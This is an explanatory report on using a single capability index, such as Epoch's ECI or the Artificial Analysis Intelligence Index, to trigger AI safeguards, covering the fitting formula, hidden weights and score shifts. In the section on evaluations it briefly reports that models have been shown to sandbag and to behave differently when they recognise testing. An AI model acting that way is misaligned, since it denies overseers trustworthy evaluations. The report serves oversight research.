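# Using a single capability index to trigger AI safeguards

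## What a capability index is and how it could trigger safeguards

A capability index is a single number that measures an AI model's general ability. Its makers compute it from the model's scores on many tests, much as a decathlon combines ten events into one points total. Researchers mostly use such indices to compare models and to track how fast the field is moving. A current proposal would also use them to decide when the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) must add safeguards, test further or stop. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as tighter security, monitoring, refusals of dangerous requests or restricted access.

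An index is built from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks become less useful over time. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so high that it no longer separates them. It is contaminated when its problems or answers appear in a model's training data, which makes the model's score unreliable, like that of a pupil who saw the exam paper the night before.

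An index inherits these faults from the benchmarks it combines, but it can remain useful after any one of them saturates. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes, uses a statistical model to put AI models and benchmarks on a common scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, explains that this makes it possible to score a model that has been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so new tests can be added as old ones saturate.

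### If-then commitments

A capability index could be used in an existing kind of rule called an if-then commitment. The developer promises that if a model has capability X, deployment or further development will wait until safeguards Y are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. His "tripwire", the capability that triggers the promise, is the ability to talk a malicious amateur through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, say more than 10 percent.

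In his example, the developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

If-then commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about AI can both accept them. Someone who expects the capability next year can expect safeguards then too, while someone who thinks it will never arrive has agreed to little more than some testing. This appeal has helped the idea spread. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and it describes if-then commitments as a key part of these documents. The commitments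 depend on finding out whether the "if" condition has been met.

### How developers test for the "if"

Developers normally decide whether a model needs safeguards by running dangerous-capability evaluations, which directly test whether the model can help cause a specific harm, such as a cyberattack. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that most policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and compare evaluation results with them.

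In principle the right test is an experiment. Give a group of novices basic equipment and the model, give a control group everything except the model, and see which group succeeds in making the weapon. Nobody can run that, so developers run substitutes, and the closer the substitute comes to the real thing, the more it costs. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, sorts them into three kinds:

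- Relative capability assessments compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model that the developer has already judged safe. They are mostly automated and take days.
- Bottleneck assessments check whether a model supplies a skill that experts think is holding attackers back, such as practical laboratory know-how. For a model near a threshold they take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if something worrying turns up.
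- Threat simulations put people through a harmless imitation of a long stretch of the attack, with and without the model. The Forum calls them "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that it is feasible to run them for every model.

The results are also easy to dispute, whether a model fails or passes. A model may fail because the testers did not try hard enough, and different prompts, extra training or better tools might have brought out the skill. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that experiments have shown models doing this. Models have also become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to behave differently. A model that passes may only be repeating memorised answers to similar tasks.

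Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, noted that company policies define thresholds with phrases like "meaningfully improved assistance", which leave much room for interpretation. He also anticipated a problem with the tests themselves. Most evaluations set tasks far easier than causing the harm, such as answering questions about biology. It is reassuring when a model fails these tasks, but a pass is neither reassuring nor a clear sign of danger, because answering questions is much easier than coaching an amateur through the work. He proposed a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so, which would be definitive but slow and expensive.

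The situation he described arrived quickly. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Because the evaluations no longer settled the question, the developers had to rely on their own judgement about their uncertainty. A capability index might fill this gap.

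### Three jobs for an index

An index could enter a safeguard rule in quite different roles, and the cost of a wrong reading depends on which one.

A **level trigger** requires action when the index passes a set value. For example, a hypothetical rule could bar developers from releasing any model that scores above 160 until outside inspectors have approved its security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed something similar in November 2026. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, measured by perplexity (how badly a model predicts the next piece of text) alongside other evaluations. If a pure level trigger gives a false alarm, a developer locks down or delays a harmless model and its users lose the benefits, while a rival whose model scored one point lower carries on. If the trigger misses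 a dangerous model, that model is released without protection, because there is no further test to catch it.

A **rate trigger** requires action when the index rises faster than a set pace. For example, a developer might have to review its safety plans if its best score climbs twice as fast this year as it did on average before. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses an ECI-type index to track the pace of progress. A change of benchmarks can bend the curve and cause a false alarm, which wastes an investigation, or a pause if the rule requires one. If the trigger misses a real acceleration, the developer needs safeguards next year that it had scheduled for the year after. The trigger will always be somewhat late, because measuring a slope takes several models. Because it responds only to changes in pace, a steady climb never sets it off, however high the index gets.

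A **screening trigger** uses a general score to start further tests and does not itself require safeguards. For example, a model that beats last year's best general score might have to undergo the full set of biological and cyber evaluations. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers some way behind the leaders, uses this kind of trigger. The developer sets threshold scores on ordinary benchmarks for question-answering, mathematics and programming, slightly below the best scores of early 2024. A model needs only light checks if it scores below all of these thresholds and below a second set on easy-to-run tests more closely related to the hazards. The first model to reach any threshold in either set must undergo the intensive evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum reports that screening is already common, and that developers typically skip dangerous-capability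 assessments for models they expect to stay well below the frontier on broad measures. Some developers instead screen by the amount of computing power used in training.

Here a false alarm leads only to days or weeks of extra testing. A miss can be as bad as under a level trigger, since the model skips the tests that would have exposed it. A developer can therefore set the bar low and accept many false alarms, and the Forum notes that developers may lean that way for this reason. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) has a similar rule for a government-run project, with a wide buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would halt the work. A level trigger set that low would stop harmless models, and raising it would let dangerous ones through.

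### The case for one number

The plainest argument for a single index is that it adds little work, since automated benchmarks take only days to run and most developers run them anyway. Public benchmarks also let outsiders check a released model's score, whereas the details of a weapons-related evaluation may be too sensitive to publish. The International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports supporters' view that a common, measurable threshold would be easier to compare and enforce than vague promises. That holds only if developers measure the same way, and the Forum warns that they often run and score the same benchmark differently.

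A general score can also be available early. Developers can track benchmark results and perplexity during training, long before they could run a laboratory study of novices using the finished model. However, an early version of a model may do badly on a benchmark simply because it has not yet had the later training. The score also cannot be both early and open to outside checks, because outsiders can check it only after release.

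Judging by existing frameworks, the strongest argument for using a capability index is that a number is hard to reinterpret afterwards. If a rule sets the threshold at 160 and a model scores 163, nobody can dispute the result by arguing over what a word like "meaningfully" means. Existing commitments leave a good deal of room for such disputes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these documents, gave one developer 0% for quantifying its risk indicators because it had not done so for any of its risks. xAI named the benchmarks it would use but, as of mid-2025, had not said which scores would lead to which response.

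Another argument for an index, besides convenience, is that a dangerous-capability evaluation can only find a danger that someone thought to test for. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has pointed out that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level of general performance. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects more such abilities to appear and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. If so, a measure of general ability is at least a reason to look harder at a model whose dangers nobody has listed yet.

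### The case against

A single capability index can hide which abilities a model has gained. Suppose an index were a plain average of ten benchmarks, one of them on virology, and a new model gained 40 points on virology and none on the others. The index would rise by 4 points, the same as for a model that gained 4 points on every benchmark. A rule based only on the index would treat the two models alike. Real indices use subtler formulas, but any single number loses most of the information in the scores behind it, and AI models are uneven enough for this to matter. Bengio and colleagues call their abilities "jagged" because the same system can answer expert questions in science and struggle to count the objects in a picture.

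Screening rules include exceptions, apparently for this reason. METR takes a model out of the light regime if its developer has specially trained it on chemical or biological data, whatever its general scores, and concedes that simple benchmarks are only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities. The Forum advises a thorough assessment of a model that gains a new way to help with laboratory work, even if it scores below the frontier on general tests. METR's draft also does not average its benchmarks. Exceeding the threshold on any one of them is enough, so a weak result in mathematics cannot offset a strong one in programming.

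Some harms also have little to do with a model's ability. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so an index built from those benchmarks would not have distinguished the two.

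An index also depends on the choice of tests. One weighted towards mathematics and programming will rise sharply when developers train hard on those skills, but will barely change when models become more persuasive. A developer that helps choose the tests has an obvious interest in the selection. Even an honest selection may be poorly suited to triggering safeguards. The Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader capabilities, which is sensible for measuring general ability. But scores on such benchmarks tend to rise together, so a skill that improves rapidly on its own is the one most likely to be left out.

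The defence is that such skills are rare. If ability in biology or hacking nearly always rises along with everything else, an index can replace the direct tests most of the time, and the exceptions can go on a short list. That is an empirical claim, and the case for writing an index into a rule depends on two empirical questions. The first is whether the score is stable enough. A model should keep its score when the index's makers repair a faulty benchmark or add a new one, and two laboratories measuring the same model should get the same result. The second is whether the score tracks harm, so that models above the threshold can do dangerous things that models below it cannot.

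## The Epoch Capabilities Index

Whether an index score is stable enough to base a rule on depends on how it is computed. Anyone can check how the ECI is computed, because Epoch AI has published the method and the code. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Three of the paper's five authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which also funded the research. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Epoch has full rights over the index.

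The ECI can compare models tested on different benchmarks because some models were tested on several of them. Ho and colleagues use this overlap to work out how hard the benchmarks are relative to each other. Similarly, if two schools set different exams and enough pupils took both, their marks would show which exam was harder, and pupils who took only one could then be compared.

### The formula

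For a model m and a benchmark b, the formula predicts a score:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- **score(m, b)** is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right, from 0 to 1.
- **C_m** is the capability of the model. This is the number that becomes the index.
- **D_b** is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale as capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
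- **α_b** is the slope of the benchmark, which sets how sharply scores climb as capability passes the difficulty. The slope is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, and shallow if easy and very hard questions are mixed.
- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve.

The S shape reflects how benchmark scores usually change with ability. Weak models all score near zero, scores climb quickly over some range of ability, and strong models all score near the top.

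For example, a hypothetical benchmark could have a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 3. Ho and colleagues estimate the capability of GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, as 2.65, which is 0.45 above the difficulty. Multiplying by the slope gives 1.35, and σ(1.35) is about 0.79, so GPT-5 should score about 79%. They estimate GPT-4's capability as 1.60, which is 0.6 below the difficulty, so it should score σ(−1.8), or about 14%. If the slope were 1, the two models would score about 61% and 35%, and the benchmark would separate them much less clearly.

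The formula also runs backwards, from a score to a capability. If s is the score and ln the natural logarithm, then

C_m = D_b + (1/α_b) × ln(s/(1 − s))

A model that scores 60% on the invented benchmark has an estimated capability of 2.2 + 0.41/3, or about 2.34. A score of 90% gives 2.93, and 95% gives 3.18. Going from 90% to 95% therefore adds 0.25 to the estimate, while going from 50% to 55% adds only 0.07. As a result, a few faulty questions can shift the estimate far more near the top of a benchmark than in the middle.

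### Fitting it to real scores

This calculation assumes that the difficulty and slope are known. At the start nobody knows them, so the method has to estimate everything at once.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing. Epoch had run some of the tests itself under consistent conditions and took the other scores from outside sources, where the prompts and tools given to a model can differ. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because the links between benchmarks come from models tested on more than one.

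From these scores a computer has to find 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, 255 numbers in all. It proceeds as follows:

1. Set every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1.
2. Use the formula to predict all 1,324 scores. Subtract each real score from its prediction, square the differences and add them up.
3. Adjust the 255 numbers so that the total shrinks, and repeat until it stops shrinking.

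This is ordinary least-squares fitting, and it takes a few seconds. The fit also includes a small penalty for large values (regularisation). Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the version that the public index formerly used, in which the penalty is roughly a tenth of the average squared value of all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Without a penalty, a model that scored 100% on every test it took would have no finite capability, because a higher number would always fit slightly better.

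The predictions depend only on the product of the slope and the gap between capability and difficulty, so many different sets of numbers give exactly the same predictions, and no amount of data can distinguish between them. For example, adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps unchanged, and doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the products unchanged.

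Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This is a convention, like the zero point and degree size of the Celsius scale. The formula then predicts a WinoGrande score of 93% for GPT-5, which has a raw capability of 2.65, and 83% for GPT-4, at 1.60.

### Where the weights hide

The fitted index has weights, but nobody has to choose them by deciding, for example, that mathematics should count for 20% of the index and programming for 30%. That is attractive for a rule, because people are likely to lobby over explicit weights.

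A benchmark's weight in the index depends partly on the formula. When the computer estimates a model's capability, each benchmark's influence is proportional to α_b × p(1 − p), where α_b is the benchmark's slope and p is the model's predicted score. If two benchmarks have the same slope, one with a predicted score of 50% has about five times as much influence as one with a predicted score of 95%. Epoch AI describes the index as giving more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal, which is sensible if the aim is to rank models. But the weights also change as models improve. A frontier model's score depends mostly on the hard benchmarks it has half solved, and there may not be many of those.

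Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They tested how much depends on this choice by dropping benchmarks at random and refitting 100 times. The field's estimated yearly progress barely changed, with a median of 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. This is reassuring about the trend but less so about any single model, because errors in individual scores can cancel out in a trend, whereas a level trigger acts on one score at a time.

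Models appeared 0.12 units more capable when measured on benchmarks for which AI companies report results than on those for which they do not. This gap is about a tenth of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the comparison is not firm evidence that companies inflate their scores, but it does not rule that out.

The weight a set of questions gets in the index depends partly on how the questions are divided into benchmarks. According to the paper, if someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the fit would in effect count it twice, even though no model had answered any new questions.

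Splitting one benchmark into two can change a model's estimated capability. Suppose a model scores 80% on a mathematics benchmark and 50% on a biology benchmark, both with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 3. Since the benchmarks have the same parameters, the formula predicts the same score for both, and the least-squares fit is the average, 65%, which corresponds to a capability of 2.41. If the mathematics benchmark is split in two and the model scores 80% on each half, the average rises to 70% and the capability to 2.48. That increase equals about seven weeks of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured. The example leaves out the penalty and holds the difficulties and slopes fixed, and the estimate for a model with results on 30 benchmarks would change much less. But the published index includes models with only a few scores, and for them the example is plausible.

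A family of benchmarks can gain extra weight in the index without anyone cheating. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* has separate entries for two versions of ARC-AGI (a set of abstract puzzles), two versions of OSWorld (which tests computer use), and the easier and harder tiers of FrontierMath. Separating them is reasonable because they differ in difficulty, but each family then enters the fit more than once, so the way a benchmark is published affects how much it counts. When a model has taken both the old and the corrected version of a FrontierMath test, Epoch avoids double counting by using only the corrected score.

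The pinned scale adds a little more arbitrariness. The choice of pin should only change the units, but the penalty depends on the raw size of the numbers, so a different pin could slightly change the results. Ho and colleagues tried other pins and found very small changes. This seems the least worrying of the hidden choices.

### How this differs from item response theory

The formula comes from item response theory (IRT), which testing experts developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Standard IRT uses passes and fails on individual questions, called items, to estimate how difficult each one is. The ECI uses whole benchmarks instead, so a model's answers to the roughly 16,000 questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, enter the fit as one percentage.

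Item-level data, which records results for each question separately, would solve the splitting problem because it would not matter whether the questions were grouped into one benchmark or two. Ho and colleagues used averages because many benchmarks do not publish results for each question, and they preferred a wide range of tests to a few well-documented ones. They call item-level fitting a promising next step.

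A plain item-level model would still have hidden weights, because each question would count as one piece of evidence. A benchmark of 16,000 questions would therefore count far more than one with 50 hard problems. Unless someone corrected for this, the index would favour the subjects that are easiest to write questions about. Counting each benchmark once is a crude way to limit this bias.

### How well one number fits

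Ho and colleagues checked the fit by comparing predicted scores with real ones. They used R², which measures how much of the variation in real scores the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The average R² was 0.71 across benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 across those with more than 40, which is good for a method that describes each model with a single number. The predictions went wrong where one company's models have a speciality. For example, Claude models beat their predicted scores on a programming benchmark and fell short on one that involves images.

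A second check used data from outside the index. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues took about 60% of the models that METR had measured, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and used it to predict the time horizons of the remaining 40%. The R² was 0.85. The fitted horizon is about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. Most single benchmarks predicted time horizons less accurately. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but on only about ten models.

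These figures are weaker evidence for a safeguard rule than they appear, because the sample runs from small models of 2023 to GPT-5, and almost any sensible measure will separate models that far apart. A threshold has to separate models with similar capabilities. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other, and a high R² over the whole range is little evidence that the order within that group is right.

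The match with METR's figures has a similar weakness, since two measures that both rise year after year will tend to correlate. METR's tasks were also all about software, so the match is not evidence about biology or persuasion. In replies to readers of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, the launch announcement, Epoch wrote that METR's tasks were not among the index's inputs. They are now, so a new comparison would partly test the index against itself. Epoch AI acknowledges that the same flaw affects its finding that individual benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.90 with the index.

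The data also do not clearly favour an S-curve over a straight line. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the S-curve. But the two can give different estimates for strong models. On the invented benchmark, a score of 95% implies a capability of 3.18 under the S-curve and 2.80 under a straight line with the same steepness at the midpoint, though a real fit would produce a somewhat different line.

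### The public scale

Raw capabilities such as 2.65 are awkward to read, so Epoch stretches the scale until Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of June 2024, sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model falls into place in proportion:

ECI of model m = 130 + 20 × (C_m − C_Sonnet)/(C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

In the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a raw capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They are about 20 points apart on the index, so one raw unit equals about 24 points. GPT-4 scores 125. The seven weeks of progress that came from splitting a benchmark equal nearly two points.

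The two anchors are a convention, and Epoch says it may revisit them. Scores have no unit and no maximum. Epoch claims that equal steps are comparable, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The steps are equal in the sense that, for any one benchmark, a 10-point rise always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. This does not guarantee that equal steps add equal amounts of danger.

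A threshold on this scale translates into expected benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. By the same formula, a hypothetical threshold of 160 would mean an expected score of about 96% on ARC-AGI and 76% on WeirdML. In the launch discussion, however, Epoch said that it had no human baseline and no value at which a model would count as artificial general intelligence.

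An early version of the index drew on 39 benchmarks, and the June 2026 version drew on 41. The current list has 59, with published scores for 264 models. Epoch corrects the scores for lucky guesses and for known errors in the questions. If a model has been tested at several settings, such as different amounts of thinking time, Epoch takes its best result on each benchmark. This suits a safety rule, which should depend on the most a model can do.

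Epoch has also changed its fitting procedure. It now uses Bayesian statistics to estimate a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, rather than the single set of values with the smallest error. A model's published score is the average of its range, and Epoch gives a 90% interval around it. Each benchmark now has its own noise level, so erratic tests count for less. Epoch now fixes the scale by requiring the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to multiply to one, so neither WinoGrande nor any other test has a special role. To get a score, a model now needs at least four results between 10% and 90%, the range where benchmarks are most informative.

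Epoch fixes the scores of the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so they have no interval. Every other model's interval describes its distance from those two. These intervals are wide at the frontier. On data from 1 September 2026, before the change of method, Epoch AI gave the top score, 162.5, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That range covers more than five months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

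### Versions for mathematics, software and hacking

Epoch also publishes scores for particular domains. For the mathematics and software versions, it keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability using only that model's results in the domain. A model needs at least two such results. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 160, and less well elsewhere.

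The hacking version, called the Cyber ECI, needed more work because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch added 34 and refitted everything together. Some models, including an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, have enough hacking results for a Cyber ECI but too few other results for a general score.

A Cyber ECI is in one respect a better trigger for cyber safeguards than the general index, because it can show that a model is unusually good at hacking for its general level. But Epoch scales all the domain versions to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, and warns against using them to compare long-term progress between fields. If every company's models became much better at hacking while their other skills improved slowly, the scaling would hide most of the surge, and a rule with a fixed Cyber ECI threshold would trigger safeguards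 too late.

### Old scores move

Because the fit estimates model scores and benchmark difficulties together, a new result for one model can change another model's score. If several new models do badly on a benchmark that had looked easy, its estimated difficulty rises, and so does the score of every older model that did well on it. Scores can also shift because the scale keeps its two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, exactly 20 points apart. If new data widen the raw gap between them, a model whose raw distance from one of the anchors hasn't changed ends up fewer points away from it.

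Epoch cautions that values "may shift slightly" for models whose own data have not changed. Over about a year, some published scores have moved by much more than that. An early table from Epoch AI, whose newest models date from September 2025, used 1,123 scores. Here are some of its values beside those of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Early table | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B (Meta) | 116.8 | 113.6 | −3.3 |
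| GPT-4, March 2023 (OpenAI) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 134.9 | 140.6 | +5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 139.9 | 143.0 | +3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 142.5 | 146.9 | +4.4 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 144.3 | 147.1 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 (Google DeepMind) | 146.2 | 145.8 | −0.4 |

Refitting does not explain all of this. Some models may have gained new results between the two tables. The early table also scored each thinking setting separately, and the figures above use the highest score. The later table combines a model's best results across settings. This difference probably accounts for part of the rise of o3 and the two Claude models. It is less likely to explain the rise of Kimi K2, which had only one entry in the early table and still gained 5.7 points, or about five months of frontier progress. For all four models that rose by more than a point,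 the early score lies outside the 90% interval that Epoch later gave.

The early table also shows that a difference of a fraction of a point means little. It gave GPT-5 149.6 at the high thinking setting and 150 at medium, even though the high setting did better on both benchmarks listed for it.

If a rule had required extra safeguards for models scoring above 145 when the early table came out, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have needed them, but o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not. By September 2026, all three scored above 145, and o3 had overtaken Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic would have learned long after release that their models should have had the safeguards from the start, even though the models had not changed.

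A regulator could avoid this by freezing one version of the fit and using its benchmark difficulties and slopes to score every later model. But the frozen version could not include new benchmarks, so it would distinguish less well between models as they saturated the old ones. Otherwise, the regulator would have to let the scores move and restate the threshold after every refit. Someone would then have to decide each time which new score corresponds to the old 145, which would bring back the interpretation that a fixed number was supposed to remove.

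## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes comparisons of them, chooses the weights of its Intelligence Index itself and discloses them, whereas the ECI's weights come from a statistical fit. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average, so anyone who has a model's benchmark scores can calculate its total, or a close approximation.

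Version 5.0.1 of the index, from November 2026, weights knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge at 25% each, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Category | Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 657 | 5% |
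| | GDP.pdf | Reasoning over long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complex work through a command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks through a command line | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual knowledge | 3,000 | 10% |
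| | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Admitting ignorance instead of guessing | same 3,000 | 5% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | 1,000 | 10% |

The index is a weighted sum of the scores, so one physics problem in CritPt is worth a quarter of an index point, about 75 times as much as one factual question in AA-Omniscience's accuracy score.

Most of the scores are the share of tasks done correctly, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, like those used in chess. Much of the rating comes from a panel of AI models that compares pairs of submissions. To convert the rating to a percentage, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%. It freezes this percentage when a model joins the index, but the rating on its website can keep changing. Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model profiles, notes that this is one reason the published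 component scores may not add up exactly to the official total.

Artificial Analysis publishes the index's weights, so readers can work out which tests raised a model's score. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 points on version 4.3, six more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, against 92% for Sol, which at a weight of 5% accounts for about two of the six points. Terminal-Bench accounts for almost two more. About a third of the gain therefore came from the model guessing less when it does not know the answer, which is welcome but has little to do with how much harm the model could help to cause. A developer that wanted to stay just under a threshold could choose not to reduce its model's guessing.

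### Nine versions in eleven months

Artificial Analysis released version 4.0 in January 2026 and had reached 5.0.1 by November. Some of the updates were repairs and others changed most of the index:

- **Version 4.1 (June)** moved weight towards tasks that a model carries out over many steps, and dropped a saturated test of instruction-following.
- **Version 4.1.1 (August)** replaced three of the AI models that grade answers and updated a test of banking customer service. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models moved by less than a point, though Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7.
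- **Version 4.2 (September)** added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, with a combined weight of 25%, and dropped GPQA Diamond.
- **Version 4.3 (September)** replaced the banking test with AutomationBench-AA and moved from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to the harder 4.0.
- **Version 4.3.2 (September)** changed how two Elo ratings were fitted and tied one of them to a new reference model. The list of benchmarks stayed the same.
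- **Version 5.0 (October)** brought in FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, removed three benchmarks outright and put 60% of the weight on tests with private questions or answers.

Scores fell steeply over the summer. In the table, the version 4.1 scores date from June and July, and the version 4.3 scores from September. The scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) and its announcement of version 4.3, and from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

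| Model | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 61 | 51 | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 55 | 42 | −13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 51 | 38 | −13 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi) | 42 | 26 | −16 |

Opus 5 had risen to 63 on version 4.1.1 of the index, so its drop from there was 12 points. A third of that drop came from replacing Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which Opus 5 and Sol had both scored 89%, with Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Opus 5 scored 49% and Sol 40%. The benchmark made up 10% of the index before and after the switch, so the switch took 4 points off Opus 5's score and 4.9 off Sol's.

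The order of the six models did not change, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 19 points to 25. Astra also tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on version 4.3, after trailing it on version 4.2 a few days earlier.

Version 5.0 changed the models' relative standings more. Astra rose from 53 to 57, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), while GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, fell from at least 42 to 32, the score given in IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report. The gap between the overall leader and the best open-weights model (one whose weights anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. IT之家 attributes this to private questions and a heavier emphasis on practical tasks, which removed the benefit of tuning a model to public tests. If that is right, the older versions overrated some open models, and a rule based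 on them would have treated those models as closer to the frontier than they were.

### A rule that says "60"

Suppose that in August 2026 a regulator had required extra safeguards for any model scoring 60 or more. Opus 5, which scored 63, would have needed them. By 9 September, the highest score on the new version of the index was 53, so the rule would have covered no models. Anthropic could have withdrawn the safeguards from Opus 5, even though the model had not changed. Astra and Fable 5.1 would not have needed safeguards either, although both outscored Opus 5 on the new version.

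The gap would have lasted for months. Google claimed that its Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in late October with a score of 59, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. That score would have missed the threshold by one point. The next leader, Claude Fable 5.2, cleared it with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

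Scores had also shifted before September. In January, version 4.0 cut the top score from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in*. An update can also push a model over a threshold. Astra would have crossed a threshold of 55 written for version 4.3 on the day version 5.0 came out, nearly two months after the model's release.

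Artificial Analysis makes the index harder when models outgrow it, so a fixed threshold becomes more lenient just when capabilities are rising fastest. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had held back changes to keep the index stable, then brought version 4.2 forward because frontier models were improving so quickly. That is sensible for customers who want to compare the newest models, but worrying for safeguards, because a model must then be more capable to reach the same score.

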